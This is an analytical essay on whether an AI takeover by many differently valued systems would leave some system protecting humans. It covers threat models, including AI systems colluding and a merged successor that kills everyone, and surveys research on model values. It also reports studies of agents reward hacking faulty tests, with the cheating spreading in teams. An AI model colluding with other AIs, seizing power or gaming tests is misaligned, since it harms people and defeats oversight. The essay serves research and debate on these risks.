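# Would many AI systems with different values make it likelier that some protect humans?

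## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to work?

Much of the literature on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerns loss of control, in which AI systems become more capable than people, pursue aims that nobody intended, and end up deciding what happens on Earth. If a single system held that power, humanity's fate would depend on its aims. But many developers are building AI, and power might end up divided among many systems. Some people find this hopeful because, among many systems with different aims, at least one may care about people. It might shield them, pay the other systems to leave them alone, or bring them back later.

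The scenario begins with a takeover, in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power and humans cannot take it back. Ryan Greenblatt uses a similar definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He excludes cases where some human group controls the systems, where the systems got their power by trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals, or where digital successors of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

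A takeover can involve more than one system. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, an American system called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 have different aims, and neither has the aims its developers wanted. The two systems agree to support each other against the humans. They then design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose aims are a compromise between theirs, and Consensus-1 kills everyone.

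A value system is what an AI system ultimately aims at and how it trades those aims off against each other. Copies of one system share one value system, so the 400,000 copies of Agent-5 count as one here. A caring system puts some positive weight on what happens to humans, an indifferent system puts none, and a hostile system puts negative weight on it. "Caring" here describes what a system's choices favour and implies nothing about feelings.

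### Why indifference would be lethal

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a system indifferent to humans would still have reasons to kill them. Living things store energy, and such a system gains by burning them whenever they yield more energy than collecting them uses. The sun holds vastly more, but the system can take both, and if it enclosed the sun in collectors, the Earth would freeze anyway. Humans who have built one superintelligence might also build a second, which gives the first a reason to remove them. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed when cars arrived and which remain only because some humans like having them around.

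The most likely mechanism is industrial expansion rather than enclosing the sun. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of the essay, commented beneath it that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate as a by-product, which he finds more important and easier to believe than enclosing the sun. Greenblatt likewise expects that systems with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion.

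Some rough numbers show how quickly that could happen. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. All the energy such an economy uses ends up as heat.

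Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, studied waste heat apart from greenhouse gases and found that energy growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Human industry now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Ten doublings would bring that to about 41 watts, a sixth of the sunlight the planet absorbs, and their formula then gives a warming of about 12°C once temperatures settle. Two more doublings give about 40°C. Binder expects growth to start slowly, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. If it then doubled every year and the growth stayed on Earth, the planet would go from very hot to unliveable about fifteen years after the build-out began. The heat would not necessarily stop the machines, because they can work in climates that would kill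 people.

John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, doubts that people would die as bystanders. He thinks they would fight if the oceans were going to boil, and that they would either defeat the AI early or be exterminated to end the threat. The plot of AI 2027 is closer to Levin's account. Consensus-1 builds around human settlements for about three months, then decides the remaining people are too much in the way and releases biological weapons. On either account, nobody survives unless some powerful system values their survival.

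Dividing the power among several indifferent systems does not change this. Greenblatt notes that if even some of them want to expand fast, fast expansion will happen unless the systems coordinate or the others fight the expanders. One expansionist system among ten placid ones could be enough to cause it. The hope therefore depends on at least one system caring about people and acting on it.

### From an intuition to an argument

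The hope is often just an intuition. People who expect to have no power themselves still feel better about a future with many powerful agents than about a future with one, because it seems likelier that at least one of many will share their values. Sharing their values is a demanding condition. Many pessimists believe in value fragility, the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly different values is worth very little by one's own, and on that view a near match is hardly better than no match. But keeping people alive is much less demanding than building the future they would have chosen, so a system with very different aims could still do it.

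In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, but if a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that the large population is safer.

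The expected share of friendly systems is a tenth whether there is one system or very many. A single system has a one-in-ten chance of being friendly, but with very many, humanity can be nearly certain that about a tenth are. If power is evenly spread, someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to go well, and who considers twice as much to be twice as good, has no reason to prefer many systems. But there is a strong reason to prefer them for someone who wants humans to survive, provided that a tenth of the power is enough to save them.

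Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably the best-known statement of pessimism about AI, accept this much. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they grant that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, humanity could perhaps get "a tenth of the universe" by making a great many AIs and hoping that the good ones struck a deal. But they deny that anyone can come near that rate with current methods, and they think a thousand AIs that each care about a slightly different strange end wouldn't help much. So they and the optimists disagree largely about whether one in ten is achievable, and much less about what would follow if it were.

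### The five premises

Written out, the argument needs all of the following.

1. The systems' value systems are distinct draws, so that when one system turns out not to care, the others still have a real chance of caring.
2. Each draw has a non-negligible chance of producing a caring system.
3. The caring is of a kind that humans would want.
4. The caring system has enough power, or enough bargaining power, to secure protection for humans.
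5. No other system undoes the protection.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each AI system's values are a separate draw, but real systems can share origins. In the scenario AI 2027, the Chinese company starts from weights that spies stole from its American rival. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Separate companies may also use similar data and training methods. If one shared cause makes every system indifferent to humans, building another in the same way doesn't make it likelier that one will protect them.

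The chance that a system cares depends on what counts as caring, and the two camps disagree less than they seem to if the word is read loosely. Christiano, in his comment on Soares's essay, could see putting the chance that an AI cares a little at 50%, but not at 10%. Soares answered that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an optimised facsimile of humanity, which he does not count as sparing anyone. He therefore objects to the third premise at least as much as to the second.

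*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists ways in which slight caring could go wrong. An AI might preserve people after editing them to suit its other preferences. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might move everyone's mind into a simulation and leave it alone, so that the first person to master the controls rules forever. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, and the list cannot show how common such outcomes would be. It does show that at least one system could care about humans without any system helping them.

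A system that cares about humans in the right way must also be able to protect them. It might be able to guard a refuge by force if it had a large enough power share, which is the fraction of all resources that it controls and can defend. With a smaller share, it would need bargaining power, the ability to secure a larger part of the gains from an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have something like this in mind when they compare humanity to small states that gain influence by joining coalitions. The merger in AI 2027 shows how a deal between AI systems could benefit humans. DeepCent-2 is much weaker than Agent-5, yet the successor system includes the aims of both. If DeepCent-2 had cared about people, the successor might have inherited some of that concern. The scenario is fictional, however, and the terms of the merger were invented.

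Protection can also fail once it is in place. A hostile system might attack people whom another system protects, or two systems with nothing against humans might go to war and make humanity what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty". Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster gains the systems almost nothing as a group, but it can decide a war between two of them, so a system in a close fight may not have time to spare for keeping the planet liveable.

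Adding systems therefore makes some of the premises likelier to hold and others less likely. With more distinct systems, it is likelier that at least one cares about humans in the right way, but also that at least one is hostile. Each system also has a smaller share of power. A lone protector holds a tenth of the power among ten equal systems, but only a hundredth among a hundred. This matters a good deal if caring is so rare that only one system in a hundred cares, but it does no harm if a constant tenth of all systems care and can act together.

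### Three forms of protection

"Protecting humans" covers several outcomes that depend on different premises. The most demanding is to leave people on a habitable Earth. The protector would need to understand little about human wishes, since people would mostly go on with the lives they already have. But every system with industry on the planet would have to limit it, and on the growth figures above they would have to begin within about a decade of the build-out. A minority of systems that cared about humans could achieve this only by persuading, paying or defeating all the others.

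A protector could instead move people into a shelter, or turn them into uploads, working digital copies of their brains. Greenblatt points out that a very weak motive to keep humans alive might lead to people living in a shelter while the oceans boil outside. Both options take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and the other systems would only have to leave one site or one set of computers alone, without changing their plans. The argument then depends more on how the protector cares about people, because Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death if the person would not accept it on reflection. The protector also has to reach people before the expansion or the fighting does.

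The third possibility is that people die but some record of them survives, and a later system uses it to revive them. This doesn't require any system that cares about people to have power at the time of the takeover. In AI 2027, robots scan the brains of the dead and keep the copies "for future study or revival", which a system could do out of curiosity alone. Soares allows that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states to sell them to aliens. But the records must last, and somebody must eventually want to use them for the good of the people recorded. The revived person must also be the same person who died, and many would dispute that they are.

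### Survival without control

Humans would not regain control of the future in any of these outcomes. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die in a takeover and that outright extinction is about 25% likely, but adds that the survivors would still be disempowered and that this would probably make the long-run future much worse. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the prospect to a terrarium and say that losing all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if some happy humans lived in what remained. Levin's forecast groups extinction with the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions.

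A commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Both concerns are reasonable, but the argument from many AI systems mainly addresses the first. For humans to regain a real say over even part of the future, some system would have to be willing not only to keep them alive but also to give them resources and accept what they chose to do with them.

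## Do more AI systems mean more independent chances?

Suppose that developers build n AI systems, that each has probability p of caring about humans in a way that helps them, and that whether one system cares has no bearing on whether another does. The chance that none of them cares is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each system independently has a 1% chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten systems and about 63% with a hundred. Doubling the number of systems nearly doubles this chance as long as the expected number that care is well below one. Beyond that, the gains shrink because one of the earlier systems probably already cares.

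Adding more systems helps little if p is tiny. With p at one in a million, a thousand systems give a chance of about 0.1%, and an even chance would take nearly 700,000. Yudkowsky and Soares give no figure, but their view implies a tiny p. They argue in If Anyone Builds It that caring about people in the right way depends on a complicated structure, which nobody is close to being able to put into an AI's drives. They blame the way developers "grow" AIs by training them instead of designing them piece by piece. All the leading companies work this way, so if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about one company's AI, they are probably right about the others too. The formula above doesn't account for this, because it treats each system's chance as independent.

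### When systems share a cause

Suppose every developer uses the same training method, and there is a 90% chance that it never produces a system that cares about humans and a 10% chance that it does so a tenth of the time. Any single system then has a 1% chance of caring. If those chances were independent, a hundred systems would have a 63% chance of including at least one that cares. Because the systems share a training method, the chance is only about 10%.

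| Number of systems | Independent, 1% each | Shared method, 1% on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The second column stops at 10% because extra systems help only if the method can produce a system that cares at all, and building more systems doesn't change whether it can. However many systems developers build in this example, the chance that at least one cares is never higher than it would be with about ten and a half independent systems.

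A shared cause makes a protector less likely to exist, but one that does exist will probably have allies, which helps if a lone system would be too weak to protect anyone. In both columns, the expected number of systems that care, among a hundred, is one. When the draws are independent and at least one system cares, fewer than two do on average. With the shared method, usually none care, but about ten do in the one case in ten where the method works.

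Using different training methods could raise the ceiling. With five methods, each with an independent 10% chance of being able to produce caring, the ceiling would be 41%. But different methods can fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for techniques that developers might stack on a single system as layers of defence, such as training on human feedback, having AIs debate each other, and inspecting a model's internals. If the layers share all their weaknesses, a problem that gets past one gets past them all. The paper lists as a possible weakness that judging work may be no easier than producing it, which would hurt any developer who relies on people to check a more capable AI's work. A flaw that defeats every layer in one system would also defeat the defences of several companies that each relied on a different layer.

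Systems built with the same method can also succeed together. If the method reliably makes AIs care about humans, the first system will already care, and the others add little. Extra systems matter most when the method works only sometimes, because a single attempt could easily fail, but at least one of many would probably succeed.

### What counts as a separate draw

Two systems are independent draws to the extent that learning how one turned out doesn't change your estimate for the other. In the shared-method example, learning that one system cares would raise the chance that the next one does from 1% to 10%, because it would show that the method can produce caring. Failures would be weaker evidence, but ten in a row would still lower the chance for the eleventh system to about 0.4%. If the draws were independent, the chance for each system would stay at 1% however the others turned out.

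Systems with different aims can still fail this test, because they may all be indifferent to humans for the same reason.

Copies of one AI system don't add independent chances that some AI will protect humans, since they all share the same values. Most AIs that ever run will be copies, because training a frontier model costs far more than running another copy of it. Copies could still fight each other if each wanted itself in particular to survive, but either all of them would care about humans or none would.

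Fine-tuned variants are harder to classify. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often to suit it to a particular job. In its *AI Companies Documentation*, the research group Epoch AI distinguishes companies whose core business includes training their own models from application developers such as Anysphere and Perplexity, which use other companies' models. A thousand applications could use the same handful of models. If a capable model already has settled aims and fine-tuning only adapts it to a task, all its variants share one value system. If the last stages of training do much to shape a model's aims, a variant for nursing and a variant for trading shares might develop different ones. Even then, both would start from the same original training, including whatever it left out.

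Successive models from one company add less to the chance that some AI protects humans than models from rival companies do. A new model usually replaces the old one, so the two rarely hold power at the same time. They also share a lot, because developers reuse data and methods and the older model may help build the newer one. An older model that used this work to serve its own aims would try to pass them on, whether or not they included concern for humans. The newer model would be a new chance at such concern only to the extent that the older one failed. Failure could replace an indifferent model with one that cares about humans, or the reverse.

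### What passes from one model to another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A student could be nearly a copy of its teacher or quite different from it, depending on what it learns besides the teacher's skills.

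Experiments show that a model can pick up another model's preferences from training data that never mentions them. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers gave a teacher model a preference and had it write solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed every mention of the thing it preferred and trained a student model on the rest. The student picked up the preference, while its accuracy at mathematics stayed within one percentage point of a comparison model's. The same happened with ordinary examples of following instructions, and the effect grew with the amount of data. With 1,000 examples, the preferred item rose about seven places in the student's ranking, and with 4,000 it rose about nine.

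*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that preferences transferred substantially less when the teacher and student were different models than when they were the same model. Transfer remained weaker even when the experimenters used the student itself to select the most effective examples. Both papers studied simple preferences that the researchers had planted, which are very different from a system's ultimate aims. Still, they suggest that a company's small models closely resemble its large ones, while a rival's model trained on the same outputs picks up less of what those outputs don't visibly express.

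A developer can also train a model directly on a rival model's judgements. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against a list of criteria. If those grades served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, Claude's judgement of what makes a good answer would help shape the new model. But a developer can choose which of the original's standards to leave out. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic expects models trained on another model's outputs without permission to lose most of the original's safeguards. A new model can therefore gain the original's abilities but only some of its standards.

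AI systems are most likely to be independent chances when their developers don't use each other's models, but even these developers train on much of the same public text and read the same research. A failed training run at the frontier is also extremely expensive, so a cautious latecomer has good reason to copy a method that has worked for another company. Still, companies choose their own fine-tuning examples and reward different behaviour. Similar methods alone can't show how alike the models are, so the models also have to be measured.

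### How many lineages there are now

A lineage here means the line of models that one developer trains from scratch, together with the variants and smaller models made from them. There are far fewer lineages than models. In the new version of its capability index that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October 2026, the top five models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Google's best model followed with 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 46. The next Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.AI, scored 32.

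Ranking developers by computing power gives a slightly different list. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers. Meta also belongs on a list of capable developers, because one of its models had the best result on one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index. Adding Moonshot to these five American developers makes six lineages at or near the frontier. Including DeepSeek, Z.AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, which also build their own models, would make eleven.

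Eleven is a generous count, because the Chinese lineages may not be very separate from the American ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse all six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. They say the companies have taken billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, and that this is the core of how they develop AI. They say Moonshot, for instance, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had already reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

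The accusers have interests of their own, and others doubt that distillation explains so much. Writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) quote a former research dean at the AI company SenseTime who calls distillation a standard industry technique and the complaints an attempt to hold China back. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that incorporating a rival's outputs into training is a difficult research problem, and that researchers have often found that a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. A Chinese model that draws on several American ones is therefore unlikely to be a copy of any of them, though it isn't a wholly independent chance either.

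Western developers also borrow from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how they can lawfully build on Chinese models whose weights are public, even if those models drew on Western ones. Its example is Inkling, a Western model that drew to some extent on Kimi. A model from a new company in a new country may therefore still descend from existing models.

About five mostly separate lineages seems a reasonable estimate for late 2026. This is a judgement that counts each American developer as nearly a full lineage and adds a little for the Chinese developers combined. If the American companies' shared methods largely determine whether an AI cares about humans, the number should be lower, perhaps close to one.

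Five is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that make the formula look encouraging. With p at 1%, five independent lineages give a chance of about 5%, and eleven give about 10%. For an even chance, p would have to be about 13% with five lineages or 6% with eleven. In the shared-method example, five systems give about 4%, only slightly less than if they were independent, because five draws are too few to get near the ceiling. Correlation lowers the chance much more if the method works either for every system or for none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it always produces caring and a 90% chance that it never does. Five systems then give a 10% chance, compared with 41% for five independent systems with the same average.

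The number of lineages could change before any takeover. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Few organisations could match that spending, and some current developers may drop out. Cheaper training would let more developers enter later, but by then the leaders would probably be well ahead, and a late system that cared about humans might have little power to protect them.

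### Being unsure is different from having many chances

"There is a 10% chance that an AI would care about us" can mean that about one AI in ten would care, or that the speaker sees a 10% chance that all AIs would care and a 90% chance that none would. With one AI, the difference doesn't matter. With ten, the first meaning gives a 65% chance that at least one cares, while the second still gives 10%.

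Much of the disagreement about AI is over general questions, such as whether training tends to give a system roughly the aims that its developers reward, and the answer will be much the same for every system trained that way. Christiano, for example, could see putting the chance that an AI cares a little about humans at 50%. If that figure reflects how much AIs vary, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of five AIs cares a little, but if it reflects his doubt about how training works in general, the chance would still be 50%.

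Most people's uncertainty is a mixture of the two. Suppose someone thinks three cases are equally likely: alignment is easy and nine AIs in ten would care about humans, it is middling and one in ten would, or it is very hard and none would. The average is one in three. Putting that average into the formula gives an 87% chance that at least one of five systems cares, but this is a mistake. Calculating the chance in each case and then averaging gives 47%. Since one system would give 33%, having five adds about 14 percentage points, not the more than 50 that the mistaken calculation suggests. Most of the real gain comes from the middling case, where the chance rises from 10% to 41%, because one system is nearly enough in the easy case and no number is enough in the hard case.

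Keeping the two apart can also make a pessimist a little more hopeful. Suppose someone thinks each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of caring, but allows a 1% chance that the argument for this is wrong and that one AI in ten would care. The chance that at least one of five systems cares is then about 0.4%, roughly 800 times what the one-in-a-million figure alone would give. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A thousand systems would raise it only to about 1.1%.

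## How much do today's AI systems differ in how they value humans?

If models from different companies value humans in nearly the same way, having several of them gives humanity fewer chances of protection than their number suggests. Researchers have no reliable way to determine a model's aims from its weights, so they mostly ask it to choose between two outcomes, repeat this thousands of times and look for a pattern in the answers.

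### From choices to a scale of values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model with no preference sometimes answers "A" every time, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

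They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x), which measures how strongly the model favours it, and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ uses the bell-shaped normal distribution to turn the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model should pick each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, it should pick the better outcome about 76% of the time.

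Such numbers explained the larger models' choices well, though they would have explained little if the models had answered at random or kept contradicting themselves. The largest models contradicted themselves, by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Simple probes of the models' internal activity could also predict the utilities, and did so better in larger models.

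Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models train on overlapping text. Part of the convergence may also come from weak models answering inconsistently, which adds noise to their utilities and makes them look different even if the underlying preferences are the same. Many of the outcomes, such as those involving asteroids, are also easy to rank for any system that has learned what people write about them. Still, the capable models are the most relevant to a takeover, and their utilities were the most similar.

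### Human lives and the interests of AIs

Mazeika and colleagues measured how a model trades one group's lives against another's by asking it about different numbers of people in each group and fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b. On such a curve, saving ten lives instead of one adds as much utility as saving a hundred instead of ten. The curves implied that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. GPT-4o also rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

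These ratios are fragile. If two groups' curves have the same slope a, one life in group X is worth e^((b_X − b_Y)/a) lives in group Y, so doubling the gap between the curves turns a ratio of ten into a hundred. The question also didn't specify what would happen to the people in the option the model rejected, so a model could treat it as a choice between two pieces of news rather than a decision about who lives. In a rerun with the original wording, GPT-4o traded about six American lives for one Japanese life. When each option also specified that the people in the other one would die, the rate fell to about 1.7.

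The comparison between humans and AIs has a similar weakness, because the prompt referred to the model as "you". GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, gave the most weight to benefits for "you", less when a note said that "you" meant an AI assistant, and the least when the benefits went to an AI assistant described in the third person. Some of the apparent selfishness may therefore come from models answering as a person would.

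Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how much such results depend on the task. They used two Llama models from Meta and one model each from Alibaba, Mistral and Anthropic. Each model compared 50 outcomes in five settings: with no stated task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates of exchange between outcomes changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life varied almost twofold.

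Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted the most. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of the study's seven world regions. It did so in two regions for the video blog and in none for the other three settings. It is hard to classify a system as caring or indifferent when its ranking of humans and AIs depends on the kind of document it is writing.

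None of these experiments measures how much of its own resources a system would spend on people. A model that would spend only a billionth of its resources on them could still choose saving a life over receiving a kayak every time, since neither choice uses any of those resources. The same limit applies to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which uses forced choices to see how newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, rank prominent people, companies and countries. For one question, the model picks which of two people it cares about more, which doesn't measure how much it cares about either.

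### Whether preferences affect behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities aren't just a product of the A-or-B format, though naming a painting, like choosing A or B, has no consequences for the model.

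*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rate highly, such as saving larger numbers of people. It compared 8,400 pairs of work samples, each with one sample produced for a highly rated outcome and one for a lower-rated outcome. Judges who didn't know which was which found no reliable difference in quality, and more than half of the pairs were ties. A model that always does its best would give the same result, so the experiment doesn't prove that the preferences are empty. But it gives little reason to expect that a model that ranks human lives highly would make an extra effort to save them.

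Apparent differences between models can also come from the prompt. An earlier experiment suggested that OpenAI's models disagree about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. Its prompt asked for advice and referred to the problem by name without describing it. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) removed those features, and all four models it tested favoured pulling the lever. GPT-4o did so at least 99% of the time.

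Surveys have similar problems. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys that compare models' values with those of human cultures. Such surveys assume that a model's answers are stable and that agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The researchers questioned both assumptions and found significant limitations in the method. Anyone who infers a model's general concern for humanity from a few questions about saving lives makes the same assumptions.

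### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Models from different companies resemble each other in other ways too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, the metaphors formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found one dominant answer and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new responses. In the original responses, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only about 3%.

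Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the original work measured similarity. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. They found that even when answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% were similar enough to count as convergence. The original work's pairs of answers still passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Changing the prompt also reliably made answers more varied. That matters less after a takeover, because nobody would be there to ask for a different answer and what happened would depend on the models' defaults.

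Models' mistakes may be a better guide to how similar they are than their metaphors, because there are usually several ways to get a question wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question gave the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, which suggests that models' errors are converging as they improve. This is only indirect evidence about values, but it weakens the assumption that one company's best model will notice what another's has missed about human welfare.

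### Where models differ

The clearest differences appear when reasonable principles conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 such conflicts. Model families differed systematically in their priorities, even when they were trained with similar objectives. Responses broke the developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios that divided the models most. The models therefore seem to differ most where the rules are vague or contradict each other. Those rules are clear that human lives matter, so differences in how models settle hard cases may be little evidence of whether some models would care about humans and others would not.

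Anthropic's and OpenAI's written rules differ on where a model's concern for people should come from. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude aims for a model that itself cares about the people it works with and about humanity. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec, and not to adopt other goals as ends in themselves. OpenAI's approach may make a takeover less likely, since it discourages a model from having goals of its own. But if a takeover happened anyway, a model that had learned to care about people might still have a reason to protect them, while one that had only learned to follow their instructions might not. Neither document is a reliable guide to how a model would behave after a takeover, because at least some of its training would have failed by then.

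Developers could also make models differ on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues had a large Llama model simulate groups of citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, and then trained a smaller Llama model to match the groups' choices between pairs of options. The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73% to 91%, including on pairs it had not seen in training. If stated preferences are this easy to change, today's models are similar partly because of what developers choose to train for. It is much less certain whether such training changes what a model would aim for once it had power.

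Models differ noticeably in how they treat each other. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observed five models in seven settings where they worked with or ran experiments on other AIs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration, and was the most likely to support a distressed subagent (an AI working under its direction) and to give its experimental subjects a way to leave. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second. Moonshot's alleged distillation of Claude could explain the resemblance, though a ranking of five models is weak evidence for that.

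An AI system's concern for other AIs could conflict with concern for humans. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such concern might make misaligned systems more likely to cooperate with each other. During a takeover, that cooperation would help the systems and harm people. Afterwards, concern for other AIs might help people indirectly, if the systems that had it were also willing to respect the interests of one that cared about humans.

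Models' treatment of animals varies even more. In a driving simulation with nine models, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals in its way and the much older GPT-4o-mini ran over 98.8%, although every model steered around rocks. Both are OpenAI models, so concern for the weak can change greatly between one company's models. When the prompt no longer mentioned moral expectations, the models almost always ran the animals over. After an AI takeover, humans would be about as powerless as those animals. But models learn from text that treats killing people as far worse than killing animals, so we can't directly infer from these results how they would treat humans.

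### How traits pass between models

Models can also become more alike after their original training. The best-known demonstration is a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes and disputes. The researchers used a prompt to tell a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes picked up the obsession, although the numbers contained no reference to cats.

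Cloud and colleagues saw no such effect when the teacher and student had different base models, the models that fine-tuning starts from. This fits the weaker transfer between different models in the later experiments on planted preferences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that service, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains those results. If the effect does require a shared base model, rival companies can keep their models' values more separate by starting from different ones.

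Agents can also influence each other while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% wrote such code anyway. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Much of that increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

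The study also reports that cheating spread between agents. From the second round on, each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the tests was labelled as accepted, so a successful cheat could serve as an example. The agents may have learned only which rules were enforced, without any change in their aims. Even so, systems that start with different standards can end up behaving alike. If systems indifferent to humans broke a rule against harming people and faced no consequences, a system that had avoided harm only because of the rule might break it too.

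Ideas could spread in the same way. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread themselves among agents, including advocacy for AI welfare. It gives its highest score to agents that act on the idea, for example by telling later agents to take protective measures. Advocacy for humans might also spread among agents, but so might arguments for dropping it.

### From present answers to later aims

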